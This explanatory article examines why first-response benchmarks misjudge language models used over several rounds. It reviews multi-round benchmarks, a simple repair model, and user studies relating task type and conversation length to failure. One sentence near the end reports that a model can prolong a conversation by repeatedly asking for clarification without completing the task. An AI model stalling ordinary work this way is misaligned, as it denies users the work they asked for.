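# Single-response benchmarks and multi-round use: how refinement changes the evaluation of language models

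## What a first-response score measures

A benchmark for language models is a set of tasks with a rule for marking what a model produces. Researchers use benchmarks to compare systems, and most of the familiar ones mark only the first reply to a complete request. Sometimes the first reply is all the user needs, as when someone asks a chatbot who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Other requests, such as one for a wedding speech, can take several rounds. Suppose the first draft runs to eight minutes and the user wants four. The second draft is short enough but leaves out the story about the boat. The third includes the story, but its tone is wrong for the family. The fourth gets the tone right but loses the opening that worked in the second, and the fifth restores that opening. A first-response benchmark would mark only the eight-minute draft, which the user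 won't deliver.

The speech took five *rounds*. A round, which many papers call a turn, is one user request and the model's reply to it. A *first-response score* counts only the model's first reply to a request, here the eight-minute draft. The user's four later messages were *refinement requests*, which ask the model to change what it has already produced. "Now write the thank-you cards" would start a new task, so it would not be a refinement request.

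Part of the trouble was that the opening message was an *underspecified request*, one that leaves out information the model needs to do the task as the user wants. Here it left out the length, the story and the tone. *A Survey on Multi-Turn Interaction Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) lists vague first instructions among five common patterns of use, along with constraints that users add later and instructions that they refine along the way. An evaluation that lets such a conversation continue needs a *round budget*, the maximum number of rounds it allows before it counts the task as failed. The wedding speech succeeds with a budget of five rounds but not with three.

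### Why benchmarks stop at the first reply

The award question comes from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, required every question to have a single indisputable answer that would not change over time. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" has at least two good answers, a city and a law firm, so the question writers had to specify which kind of place they meant, as a user would otherwise do in a second message. A second person then answered each question independently, and the team kept only the questions on which both agreed. Each question could therefore be graded from one reply, by comparing the model's short answer with the agreed one.

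SimpleQA is quick to run and large enough that scores should vary little from one run to the next. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that it covers only short questions with one checkable answer, and that it is still unknown whether a good score carries over to long replies containing many facts.

Many benchmarks besides SimpleQA use answers that a program can check. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Of these, 81.3% used exact matching at least in part, and 40.7% used nothing else. Only 13.0% used human ratings, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. Bean and colleagues note that multiple-choice questions are easy to score but rarely resemble real use, while free text is more realistic but harder to score. The prevalence of exact matching suggests that few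 benchmarks assess repeated revisions, but this evidence is indirect because the review did not count rounds and left out tests that companies publish outside the conferences.

Extra rounds also make evaluation more expensive. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) faced this problem when they built *MINT*, an early test of problem-solving over several rounds. One of their source datasets has 7,405 questions, so running five rounds on each would take at least 37,000 calls to the model. They estimated that a person would need 96 seconds to write feedback on one round, and that a hundred comments would cost about 90 US dollars. They also expected human standards to vary. So they cut their pool of 29,307 tasks to 586 and had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, write the comments.

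A single-response test avoids all this. Every model gets the same input, anyone can repeat the run, and no user has to take part. These advantages explain why the format lasted even though everyone involved knew that people hold conversations with models.

### Fixed conversations and live ones

In a *static multi-round test*, the designers fix the earlier conversation in advance and score only the next reply. In an *interactive test*, each user message depends on what the model has just done. The user may be a person or a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the part. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two kinds of test by whether the model's reply can change what comes next. For example, a clarifying question may bring out a missing constraint in an interactive test, but no one answers it in a static test.

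MT-Bench was one of the first well-known benchmarks with more than one round, but half of its score still comes from first responses. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced it with 80 two-round questions in eight categories. One writing question first asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then asks the model to rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A. GPT-4 marks both replies out of ten, and the score is the average of all 160 marks.

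The second request is a real refinement request because it applies to the model's own first reply, but its wording never varies. If the first post was dull, the request still mentions only the letter A. Li and colleagues therefore classify the MT-Bench family as largely static, while *One Battle After Another* (2025) separates fixed question sequences from complete conversation logs. Multi-IF, a later multilingual test, has the same limit. As *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) points out, its added rounds accumulate scripted constraints regardless of what the model has produced.

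Kwan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *MT-Eval*, went for longer conversations, 168 of them with 1,170 rounds in all. After looking through records of real chats they settled on four patterns, which they illustrate with *The Hobbit*:

- Recollection: the user says at the start that every reply must begin with the letter C, and the model has to keep to it.
- Expansion: after five facts about *The Hobbit*, the user asks for five about *The Great Gatsby*.
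- Refinement: the user wants the *Hobbit* facts again, this time in JSON, a structured data format.
- Follow-up: the user picks up something in the last reply and asks what else Tolkien wrote.

Refinement is the only part of MT-Eval that resembles the work on the wedding speech. Each task runs for six rounds, with a new constraint added in each round, and every model's scores fell as the constraints accumulated.

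Kwan and colleagues also gave four models either their own earlier replies or human-checked GPT-4 replies as conversation history. All four scored higher on refinement with the checked history, and Vicuna-13B, a small open model, rose from 6.37 to 7.15 out of ten. This is probably because the model no longer builds on its own mistakes and the good replies serve as examples. A static test with a polished history can therefore overstate the performance of a model that would have made mistakes in earlier rounds.

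*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), from the data company Scale AI, is a current example of a static benchmark. It contains 273 conversations of up to ten rounds. The model under test receives the whole conversation, including assistant replies that it did not necessarily write, and only its answer to the last user message is scored. In one conversation, the user mentions a girlfriend's nut allergy while looking for a restaurant and later asks for dessert recipes. For each conversation, a person wrote a yes-or-no question, such as whether any of the recipes contain nuts, and a second language model uses it to judge the reply. This judge agreed with experienced human raters 93% of the time, compared with 36% when it had only the raw conversation.

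Two of the four categories test whether a model follows early instructions and remembers what the user has said. Another tests whether it stands by its own earlier statements when the user casually contradicts them. The fourth, version editing, is the most similar to the wedding speech. For example, the user may have gone through several versions of a schedule and want to return to an earlier one and change it. *MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta and Siegel, 2026) revised 54 of the tasks, replaced the judge model, and found version editing the hardest category by a clear margin. The best model passed 57.50% of the items in this category, and the average was about 38.5%. However, the original set had only 41 conversations of this type, so each one moves the category score by more than two points.

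Overall scores have risen quickly. The best model in the original paper reached 41.4%, and by spring 2026 Muse Spark led the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge* page with 75.52%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 71.37%. Neither figure estimates how often models fail in ordinary conversation, because the designers kept only items on which at least three of six models from 2024 had failed. MultiChallenge can show that a model copes with a complicated editing session, but because the model replies only once, however long the history, it cannot show whether a user could have fixed a bad reply with one more message.

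### A simple model of repair

That last quantity is easy to put into a formula. Suppose a system solves a task in the first round with probability p. If it fails, the user sends a refinement request, and each such request repairs the failure with probability r. The chance that the task is still unsolved after the first round is 1 − p, and every later round multiplies it by 1 − r. After k rounds there have been k − 1 chances of repair, so

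success within k rounds = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)^(k−1).

*Success within k rounds* is the share of tasks solved by the k-th round. At k = 1, the second bracket drops out, leaving p, the first-response score.

In an invented example, System A is better than System B at first drafts (p = 0.40 versus 0.30) but worse at repairs (r = 0.10 versus 0.40).

| Rounds allowed | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
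| 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.75 |

A scores ten points higher than B on a single-round benchmark. After one refinement request, B leads by twelve points, and after a second it leads by about 23. B would still have overtaken A by the second round with a lower repair rate, as long as that rate was above roughly 0.23.

Pass@k, a common measure for code, is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. It differs from the formula above because it involves no feedback. In the model above, independent attempts are the special case r = p. When System A's first response fails, its user has a better chance of success by starting a new conversation (0.40) than by asking for a correction (0.10). Starting again would raise the chance of success within two attempts from 0.46 to 0.64.

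All these numbers are made up, and real repair rates change from round to round. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, found that most models lose 60–80% of their ability to debug their own code within two or three attempts. *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation* (2025) measures almost exactly the formula's r, the effect of each attempt on the problems still unsolved. This effect also shrinks exponentially, at a rate that depends on the model.

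Some of this decline would appear even if the model's chance of fixing each task stayed the same. If 50 of 100 failed tasks have a 60% chance of being fixed at each request and the other 50 can't be fixed, the first refinement request fixes 30 of the 100 on average. The second fixes 12 of the remaining 70. The measured repair rate falls from 0.30 to 0.17 because the first request already fixed most of the fixable tasks. A constant r therefore probably overestimates repairs in later rounds.

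The formula also assumes that success is permanent: the user recognises a good answer and stops. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derive the same expression for that ideal case, and then a more general one in which a revision can spoil a correct answer. Call c the chance that a correct answer survives a revision. Then

accuracy after a revision = c × (accuracy before) + r × (1 − accuracy before),

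and over many rounds accuracy settles at r / (1 − c + r). The starting value p has vanished from that limit, so in the long run the first-response score makes no difference at all. If System A keeps its correct answers only 80% of the time, its accuracy slides from 0.40 to 0.38 to 0.37 and on towards 0.33. Each round of "improvement" makes it slightly worse.

Yang and colleagues tested the general formula on eight models and eight datasets over five revisions and found a close fit. They used *self-refinement*, asking the model the same question again without telling it what was wrong. A user who says that the speech is four minutes too long gives the model much more information, and both r and c may well be different in that case.

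### Three ways to misread the score

A first-response score usually measures first responses fairly. People make errors when they use it to predict what users will end up with, and the model above shows how each error can arise.

A first-response score can understate how useful a system is to people who refine its output. System B fails on 70% of first attempts, but a user willing to send two refinement requests gets a usable result 75% of the time. This is likely wherever the first request is underspecified and the failures are easy to point out, as with the speech.

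A first-response score can also be too high as an estimate of how a model does over several rounds. One reason is that responses can get worse with refinement, as when System A's score falls from 0.40 towards 0.33. Another is that a benchmark usually supplies a complete request, while a real user supplies only part of one. Kwan and colleagues found a similar effect when they scored the same queries in isolation and within a conversation. All ten models did worse in conversation, by 0.49 to 2.08 points out of ten.

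A first-response score can also put models in the wrong order, which matters most to anyone using a benchmark to choose between them. In the same comparison, the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat scored higher than Vicuna-13B on isolated queries (7.55 to 7.10) but lower in conversation (5.47 to 6.45). *RankJudge* (2026) sums up the research since then by stating that single-round ability does not transfer to success over several rounds. That seems too strong, at least for these data. The two Llama models fell a long way and the leader slipped to third, but the other seven models kept the same relative order, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.78. The first-response ranking of those ten models was therefore a decent guide, with a few large errors. Wang and colleagues also found a reversal in their tests, where Claude Instant trailed Claude 2 by 14 points with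 one round allowed but led it by six with five.

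## How many requests each kind of task takes: a one-week study of 19 users

A first-response score is most likely to mislead on tasks where people send more requests after the first reply. Identifying those tasks requires counting requests in actual use, which Shi, Yang and colleagues (2025) did in *LLMartini* while designing a tool for comparing and combining replies from several chatbots. They first surveyed 383 people, 93% of whom reported using two or more models. They then built a website that offered four chatbots at once and recorded how 19 people used it for a week.

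### A week with four chatbots

The site connected to DeepSeek, ChatGPT, Gemini and Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance. The user typed a request once. The first model on the list answered automatically, and the user could call up the other three and see summaries of their replies side by side. The user could also regenerate a reply and choose which reply or replies the next request would build on.

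Shi and colleagues asked the participants, whose average age was 25, to follow their normal habits, but also required them to complete at least ten distinct types of task and send at least 70 requests each. After each request, participants had to like or dislike at least one reply and write a comment. Each participant received a gift card worth 15 to 30 US dollars, depending on how much data they contributed.

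After removing errors, the team had 1,893 valid queries, about 100 per person, and 8,058 model interactions. A query is one message from the user, so each query counts as one round. An interaction is one reply from one model, so a query sent to all four chatbots produces at least four. Users sent 58.5% of their queries to all four and consulted 3.26 models per query on average. The totals give 4.26 interactions per query, one more than the average number of models consulted. If both figures come from the same records, the difference is regenerated replies, roughly one per query. A user who read four drafts of a poem, regenerated one and stopped would still have used only one round.

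### From queries to tasks

Shi and colleagues grouped queries into tasks by splitting each session wherever the topic changed significantly and keeping follow-up questions on the same topic together. A request for a wedding speech and a later request to shorten it would count as one task with two rounds. A question about tax returns in the same session would start a second task.

They then sorted the tasks with a mixture of human and machine labelling. The researchers classified 50 varied tasks by hand and gave the result to DeepSeek as a guide. DeepSeek went through the remaining tasks and created a new category whenever none of the existing ones fitted. The researchers checked and adjusted the categories, and finally had the model reclassify everything with the settled list. This gave them 66 topics, such as programming or event planning, and a separate classification by what the user was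 trying to do. The second one has four main purposes:

- Content generation covers new text, code and ideas. It includes creative writing, opinion pieces, simulated dialogue, code, explanations and question writing.
- Content editing covers changes to existing text, such as polishing it or altering its emotional tone.
- Information retrieval covers looking up, comparing and extracting facts.
- Problem solving covers recommendations, analysis, exercises and the design of solutions.

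Problem solving was the most common purpose, at 61.91% of tasks, but content generation took considerably more rounds per task. The topics that took the most rounds were programming, business and event planning, while questions about health and diet were the most common.

It is hard to tell how large these differences were, because Shi and colleagues show the averages only in charts. They describe both differences as significant without reporting a statistical test, and they don't give the total number of tasks. If all 19 people met the minimum of ten task types, there were at least 190 tasks, which puts the overall average between one and ten rounds. That range is too wide to tell whether, for example, content generation took six rounds where problem solving took two, or only three.

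### Do creative tasks need refinement?

Shi and colleagues infer from the higher request count that content generation often needs several rounds of refinement. This fits the wedding speech example and may well be right, but the count is only weak evidence for it.

Content generation, however, is much broader than creative work. A user who practises for a job interview with a chatbot might exchange ten messages without asking it to change anything. That would probably count as simulated dialogue, which is a kind of content generation. Code is also in this category, and programming was one of the three topics with the most rounds, so programmers fixing their code could account for a good part of the result. The other two, business and event planning, look more like problem solving than creative writing. Shi and colleagues describe all three as complex tasks. Perhaps people send more messages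 when a task has many parts, whether or not it is creative.

The grouping rule also counts rounds that aren't refinement. If the wedding speaker went on to ask for thank-you cards, the topic would arguably still be the wedding, and the new request would count as another round of the old task. Such requests are common. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) breaks down user messages from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. About 55% of the follow-ups in multi-round conversations were new requests, and about 43% asked the model to try again, usually with some feedback. One example of a new request is a second translation into Viennese with different content, which Shi and colleagues' rule would probably put in the same task as the first.

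Many of the messages people send a language model during a writing task are not requests for revision. In the writing experiment described in *Authorship Drift* (2026), participants sent 1,410 messages, an average of 4.67 each. Only 21.6% were requests for editing and 7.4% were for a review, while 26.1% were for drafting, 16.3% for information searches and 13.1% for ideas. Some of the drafting requests may have replaced text that the user disliked, so the share of refinement could be higher than the editing figure. Even so, counting all 3.67 messages after the first as corrections would overstate the amount of refinement.

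The participants in that experiment also varied widely, sending between one and 25 messages. In a study with 19 people and 66 topics, one persistent user can shift a category's average. If 19 tasks in a category take four rounds each and a twentieth takes 25, the average rises from four to just over five. Some of Shi and colleagues' topics came up fewer than ten times during the week. They acknowledge that several categories have few responses and that a small group of users could sway their model recommendations. Both problems also apply to the round counts.

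The quotas could have raised or lowered the number of requests per task. A user with 20 requests left to make can ask for another ending to a story more easily than think of a new task, and the payment scheme rewarded contributing more data. But every extra request also required another rating and comment, which gave users a reason to stop early. The net effect probably differed between tasks and so distorted the comparison between them, because a story can always have another version, while a factual question is usually finished once the user has the answer. The requirement to try ten types of task also makes the 61.91% a poor estimate of how often people solve everyday problems with chatbots.

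Showing users replies from four models also complicates the request counts. In interviews, users said that one or two replies were enough for a factual question but that they liked to see several for content generation. Seeing several drafts might save a round if one is good enough, or add a round if the user wants the opening of one and the ending of another. Separating these effects would require a comparison group that used a single chatbot.

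There is also no record of whether a task ended with something the user wanted. A task with six rounds might have produced a finished speech, or the user might have given up after the sixth. The likes and dislikes could have helped distinguish these outcomes, but Shi and colleagues used them to compare the models and didn't report how they changed from the first round of a task to the last.

### Creation and advice in a controlled experiment

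A later experiment avoids several of these problems. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to creation or advice tasks and to a delay of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before each reply began. They analysed data from 240 participants, who all used GPT-4o. Participants did not have to send a minimum number of messages, and each received four dollars.

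Each participant did three tasks of one type. Those in the creation group wrote a slogan for a school collaboration platform, developed an activity to keep distracted students on task, and filled in the missing middle of an article about learning languages. Those in the advice group suggested ways for a colleague to concentrate at home, looked for gaps in a memo comparing two job options, and improved an email to a friend who was thinking of becoming a full-time artist.

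The creation group sent 6.20 new messages on average and the advice group 5.14, a statistically significant difference (F(1, 236) = 8.57, p = .004). The length of the delay had no significant effect on the number of messages, although a few participants said long waits led them to put more into each one.

These totals cover all three tasks, so the averages per task are 2.07 and 1.71 rounds. If everyone opened each task with one message, the creation group sent 1.07 follow-ups per task and the advice group sent 0.71. That is about 50% more, but only about one extra message every three tasks. The standardised difference (Cohen's d) was fairly small, at 0.40, and the two groups overlapped a great deal.

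Worse replies don't seem to explain the extra messages, since the creation group rated the model's replies as clearer, more relevant and more useful than the advice group did. Tan and colleagues suggest that in open-ended work each new message can bring another idea, whereas someone seeking advice can stop at the first satisfactory answer. This is plausible for the slogan task, since a user might want ten more slogans even if the first ten were decent. So a high round count needn't indicate a low first-response score. But Tan and colleagues didn't separate refinements from other requests or analyse the three tasks individually, so the slogan task could account for most of the difference.

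The instructions may have contributed as well. Those for all three creation tasks asked participants to use the assistant to brainstorm and refine ideas, or gave this as an option. Those for the advice tasks asked them to use it to suggest, assess or improve something. A participant who reads "refine" has a reason, unrelated to creativity, to send a second message. The email task, which counted as advice, consisted of revising a draft.

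In records of ordinary use, creative work doesn't clearly take more rounds than other tasks. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), an analysis of WildChat conversations, reports an average of 3.13 rounds for tutoring and for health and self-care, 2.96 for relationships and personal reflection, 2.91 for creative ideation and 2.57 for personal writing. These are averages per conversation, and a conversation can contain several tasks. In *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026), a small student study, brainstorming had the lowest follow-up rate of any type of request, at 30.8% of 13 conversations.

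The conflict with Tan and colleagues may be partly due to the kind of advice. Their participants advised an imaginary colleague and had all the facts on the screen. Someone asking about their own health or relationship may need several messages just to describe the situation, and may have more reason to question the answer. If so, knowing that a task is "advice" is of little use for predicting the number of rounds unless we also know whose problem it is.

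### The same questions with three models

The number of rounds also depends on how well the model carries out each request. *KIWI* (Xu, Lo and colleagues, 2024) compared three models from 2023 on the same writing tasks, with experts who didn't know which model they were using. The models are long out of date, but the comparison is unusually well controlled.

The tasks were 78 research questions about language processing, such as how developers assemble the text used to train language models. For each question, a model wrote a first draft based on passages from relevant papers. An expert then asked for one revision at a time and rated each result. If the model had not fully followed the instruction, the expert could correct the text by hand. A session ended when the expert was satisfied or after ten requests. Each model worked on all 78 questions, and no expert answered the same question twice.

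Experts sent an average of 4.7 revision requests with GPT-4, 5.2 with GPT-3.5 and 6.3 with Llama 2. These counts exclude the first draft, so the total number of rounds is one higher for each model. On the same questions, the weakest model took about a third more revision requests than the strongest.

Xu and colleagues also recorded whether each request was for new information or for a change of style, a category that includes cutting and reordering the text. Their totals give the following averages per session:

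| Model | Revision requests | For information | For style | Corrected by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.7 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.2 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Llama 2 | 6.3 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 1.9 |

The experts asked GPT-4 and Llama 2 for new information equally often. Nearly all the extra requests to Llama 2 concerned style. It satisfied the expert on only 15% of style requests, compared with around 70% for GPT-4. The revisions themselves may have created some of the extra work. Across the three models, the most common fault in unsatisfactory revisions, at 31%, was a change the expert hadn't asked for. One expert asked for shorter paragraphs and got them, but the model also added a paragraph and removed information from the earlier answer.

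GPT-4 successfully followed 59% of all requests and Llama 2 only 27%. That comes to about 2.8 successful revisions per session for GPT-4 and 1.7 for Llama 2. Hand corrections bring the totals to 3.5 and 3.6, so the experts ended up with almost the same number of successful changes with either model. It seems that a research answer of this kind needed three or four changes to satisfy an expert, and that the weaker model needed more requests and more hand corrections to make them.

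The true gap between the models is probably wider than the averages suggest, because the limit of ten requests cut off the longest sessions and the expert could sometimes make a correction by hand instead of asking again. Xu and colleagues allowed these corrections so that users wouldn't get stuck repeating a request that the model couldn't carry out.

The choice of system may also matter in searches for information. In *Data Discovery using LLMs* (2025), people looked for datasets with either ChatGPT or Perplexity, an AI search service. The number of queries didn't differ significantly between the two search tasks. In both tasks, though, users averaged more queries with Perplexity than with ChatGPT (4.25 versus 3.69 in one and 4.94 versus 3.62 in the other). Each average comes from only 16 sessions, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison by Xu and colleagues.

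Another possible explanation of the result is that the four chatbots in Shi and colleagues' study were worse at content generation than at problem solving, so the 19 users needed more attempts to get what they wanted. The reported averages combine all four chatbots, and users could switch between them at any point in a task. A user with a better model might need fewer rounds for the same story, or use the same number and ask for more.

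## When more rounds mean trouble: 194 student conversations

Ojewale and colleagues recorded how many requests people sent, as the one-week study of 19 users did, and also whether people got what they wanted. They built MonitrLLM, a browser extension for submitting a ChatGPT conversation along with the user's account of how it went, and tested it for two weeks with 26 students at a university in the north-eastern United States. The students used ChatGPT as they normally would and chose which conversations to submit. The researchers encouraged them to submit at least one a day but set no quota, and offered a raffle for six $50 gift cards as a reward.

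### Linking the transcript to the outcome

On the form, students described the conversation, gave its purpose, noted how it had gone, linked to the transcript and rated their satisfaction from one to five. They sent in 206 reports, but some of the links later stopped working, which left 194 conversations from 25 students. About half of the conversations were for coursework or research.

The transcript shows how many rounds a conversation took, but often not whether the result was any good. One student sent 16 follow-ups and rated the conversation four out of five, so the session looked productive from the transcript and the rating. The student mentioned only in the note that the replies were "helpful, but wasn't accurate about 10% of the time", with wrong facts and citations among the errors.

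Two of the researchers coded every conversation independently and then discussed their disagreements until they agreed. They read the student's purpose and note before the transcript. They counted a conversation as a failure only if the note or the rating indicated that the student had not achieved the goal, however bad the transcript looked.

By this rule, 45 conversations failed, or about 23%. Low ratings alone would not have identified most of them, because students rated only 6.2% of conversations, about 12, one or two. At least 33 of the 45 failures were therefore rated three or higher. The rule defines failure fairly broadly. It includes the conversation with 16 follow-ups, though the student found it helpful and may well have finished the task.

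### Follow-ups by task

Overall, 61.5% of conversations had at least one follow-up, meaning any user message after the first. The rate varied a lot between types of request:

| Request type | Conversations | With a follow-up | Mean rounds | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and debugging | 25 | 80.0% | 5.32 | 32.0% |
| Writing and editing | 26 | 69.2% | 5.88 | 26.9% |
| Planning and advice | 26 | 69.2% | 2.81 | 11.5% |
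| Brainstorming | 13 | 30.8% | not given | 15.4% |

Writing and planning had the same follow-up rate, 18 conversations out of 26, but the writing conversations were twice as long on average. Without the eight one-round conversations in each group, the averages are about 8 rounds for writing and 3.6 for planning. This may be because students keep revising an essay but ask only one or two more questions when planning a trip. But with so few conversations, one or two very long ones about essays could account for much of the difference.

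"Creative work" often covers both brainstorming and writing, but in these conversations students followed up much less often when brainstorming than when writing. Perhaps this is because a student can ask for twenty titles at once and pick one, whereas an email has to be right from beginning to end. This explanation would not fit well with the suggestion by Tan and colleagues that people keep sending messages in open-ended work because each one can bring another idea. But there were only 13 brainstorming conversations. Four had a follow-up (30.8%), and three more would have raised the rate to 54%.

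The writing category includes emails, essays, personal statements and requests to shorten a text. Only two of the 194 conversations were for a creative hobby, so the pilot provides almost no evidence about stories or poems.

### Longer conversations failed more often

Conversations with a follow-up failed 30.0% of the time, compared with 12.0% for single exchanges. These percentages fit 36 failures out of 120 and 9 out of 75, which add up to 195 conversations rather than 194. If the conversations were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would be about 7 to 29 percentage points. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because each student contributed about eight conversations.

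Failed conversations averaged 6.11 user messages (median four) and successful ones 3.12 (median two). The difference remained when Ojewale and colleagues capped the counts at 10, 15 or 20 messages, so a few very long conversations don't explain it.

They conclude that a long interaction is a sign of difficulty rather than of productive use. Some of the students' notes support this. One student gave up on a long coding session because more troubleshooting felt like too much work. Another complained that the model kept writing new commands when the old ones needed only small changes, and eventually tried a different programming language. The most common failure, with 15 cases, was that the model misunderstood the request, which often led to extra rounds because the student had to restate it.

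Even so, 84 of the 120 conversations with a follow-up succeeded. The 12.0% isn't a first-response failure rate either, because many students who got a bad first reply will have sent another message, which puts them outside the single-exchange group. Anywhere from none to all of the 84 successes could have started with a good reply that the student then built on, and the rest would be repairs of a bad one. If no failed conversation began with a good reply, the share of good first replies could be anywhere from 34% to 77%, and the number of rounds can't narrow that range.

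### Other reasons for the gap

Harder tasks may take longer and fail more often. Coding had both the highest follow-up rate and a high failure rate. But differences between types of request can't explain most of the gap. If failure depended only on the type of request, then based on the reported rates, about 24% of conversations with follow-ups would have failed, compared with 22% of those without. Ojewale and colleagues don't give follow-up rates for every type, but even the most extreme assumption about the missing rates produces a gap of only about six points, a third of the actual gap.

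Tasks of the same type also differ in difficulty, which the pilot doesn't measure. One student may be missing a bracket, while another has a program that crashes once a week for no obvious reason. The second problem would take more rounds and go unsolved more often even if every round helped.

Longer conversations also have more chances to go wrong. Suppose each round has a 12% chance of producing a fault that the student mentions in the note. After three rounds, the chance of at least one fault is 1 − 0.88³, or 32%. So a gap of this size could appear even if later rounds went no worse than the first. The same problem affects *SENSE-7* (2025), in which people rated the empathy of a chatbot's replies over 695 conversations. Conversations with at least one poor rating averaged 11.7 rounds and the others 9.5, but longer conversations also contain more replies that could be rated poorly.

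The coding of failures may have contributed a little. One of the six failure types, with ten cases, requires repeated attempts that never reach a usable result, so a single exchange can't qualify. Without those ten cases, the failure rate for conversations with follow-ups drops to 21.7%, still well above 12.0%.

The students' choice of what to submit is harder to account for. The researchers asked for conversations worth reflecting on, and a long struggle may be more memorable than a long session that went well. If students submitted every long failure but only half of their long successes, the true failure rate for conversations with follow-ups would be about 18%. They may also have left out many quick successes. If they left out half of those too, the 12.0% would fall to about 6%, and the ratio between the two rates would hardly change. The comparison is misleading only if students selected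 long and short conversations differently, and there is no way to tell whether they did. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge the self-selection and present their results as a demonstration of the tool, not as general findings about students.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding*, found a similar pattern in a larger collection of 378 multi-round coding conversations from two public datasets. Bug fixing made up 11.5% to 15.1% of the tasks in conversations of two to four rounds, but 25.5% in those of five rounds. Satisfaction also fell as conversations got longer. They infer that long conversations usually begin with a reply that missed what the user needed.

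This is probably true of many of them, but a language model, not the users, gave the satisfaction scores after reading the transcripts. The bug may also have been in code that the user wrote before opening the chat, in which case a long conversation reflects a hard bug rather than a bad first reply.

### The opposite reading

Others treat long conversations as a good sign. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor*, a 2024 study of Microsoft's chatbot Zo, used the number of exchanges per session as one of its two main measures of engagement. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) links refinement to skill. It checks 9,830 multi-round conversations with Claude for 11 behaviours that Anthropic associates with using AI well. One of these is refining the work instead of accepting the first response. The 85.7% of conversations that included refinement showed an average of 2.67 of the other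 behaviours, compared with 1.33 in the rest. Anthropic advises users to treat the first response as a starting point.

Anthropic and Ojewale and colleagues may be describing much the same thing. In the conversations with refinement, users were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning and four times as likely to point out missing context. Both are sensible things to do, but people also do them when a reply is poor. A skilled user who got a bad reply would count as fluent in Anthropic's index and might well count as a failure in the student pilot.

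The index doesn't measure whether users got what they wanted, so it can't show that refinement helped. Users also have more opportunities to display each behaviour in a longer conversation. Anthropic notes that task complexity could explain both the refinement and the other behaviours.

### What the extra messages ask for

Part of the disagreement comes from treating all follow-ups as the same kind of message. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* used GPT-4o to classify user messages in WildChat's multi-round conversations. New requests were the largest group, at 40.40% of all user messages, and opening messages made up 27.07%. Another 31.28% were re-attempts, in which the user asked the model to try again, mostly with feedback (26.51%) but sometimes without any (4.77%). Only 1.25% were praise. A conversation with six rounds could therefore be one essay revised five times or six unrelated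 questions.

Even a re-attempt doesn't always mean that something went wrong. One user asked for 20 summer-camp themes and then for 20 more, this time creative ones. The first list may have been dull, or the user may have liked it and wanted a longer one. Another user asked what wearing a hood means in a fictional world they were inventing, and then how different social classes there see it. This also counts as a re-attempt with feedback, although it looks more like curiosity than a complaint. The classification prompt contained only the user's two messages and not the model's reply, so GPT-4o had little information for judging why the user had written again.

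After the fifth round, 83.15% of user messages were re-attempts with feedback, which fits the view that long conversations are mostly work on the same thing. This percentage doesn't show whether that work was a struggle, since the category includes the summer camp and the hoods.

The proportions also depend heavily on who labels the follow-ups and by what rules. In *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), another language model labelled 10,000 follow-ups from the same WildChat collection, classing 82% as neutral, 17% as negative feedback and 1% as positive. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and counted 165 of 179 follow-ups as feedback.

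The share of follow-ups that contain feedback or repeat an earlier request is 18%, about 45% or 92%, depending on the source. Liu and colleagues included rephrased requests and requests for missing information, which partly explains their high figure. Nearly half of their follow-ups also came from the fifth round or later, where almost every message was feedback. Automatic labels can be quite inaccurate too. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) tested their own method on a different set of chats. It flagged 134 cases of feedback, of which only 58 were correct.

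Better labels would still not show whether a conversation succeeded. Praise is rare because satisfied users often leave without comment. Users who give up often do the same, so both kinds of transcript may end with a request for a change and the model's reply.

A model can also prolong a conversation by repeatedly asking for clarification without completing the task, as *Asking Forever* (Coalson, Fang and Hong, 2026) points out.

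### What a round count is good for

Web search researchers met the same problem years earlier. Awadallah, White and colleagues observed in *Struggling or Exploring?* (2014) that someone who issues many queries may be failing to find something or exploring a topic on purpose. Both kinds of session are similar in length and number of queries, so other information is needed to tell them apart.

A round count can still help choose which conversations to examine. In the student pilot, a rule that flagged every conversation with a follow-up would have caught 36 of the 45 failures. It would also have flagged 84 successes, so about seven in ten flags would have been false alarms. The rule may be acceptable for picking transcripts to read, but it is far too inaccurate for scoring a model.

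A round count can also show, even without an outcome measure, how much typing and computing a kind of task requires and where single-response tests cover little of what people do. If the students' writing conversations are at all typical, a benchmark that stops after one reply misses most of the rounds in such work. But the count can't show whether the later rounds corrected the first reply, extended it or achieved nothing.

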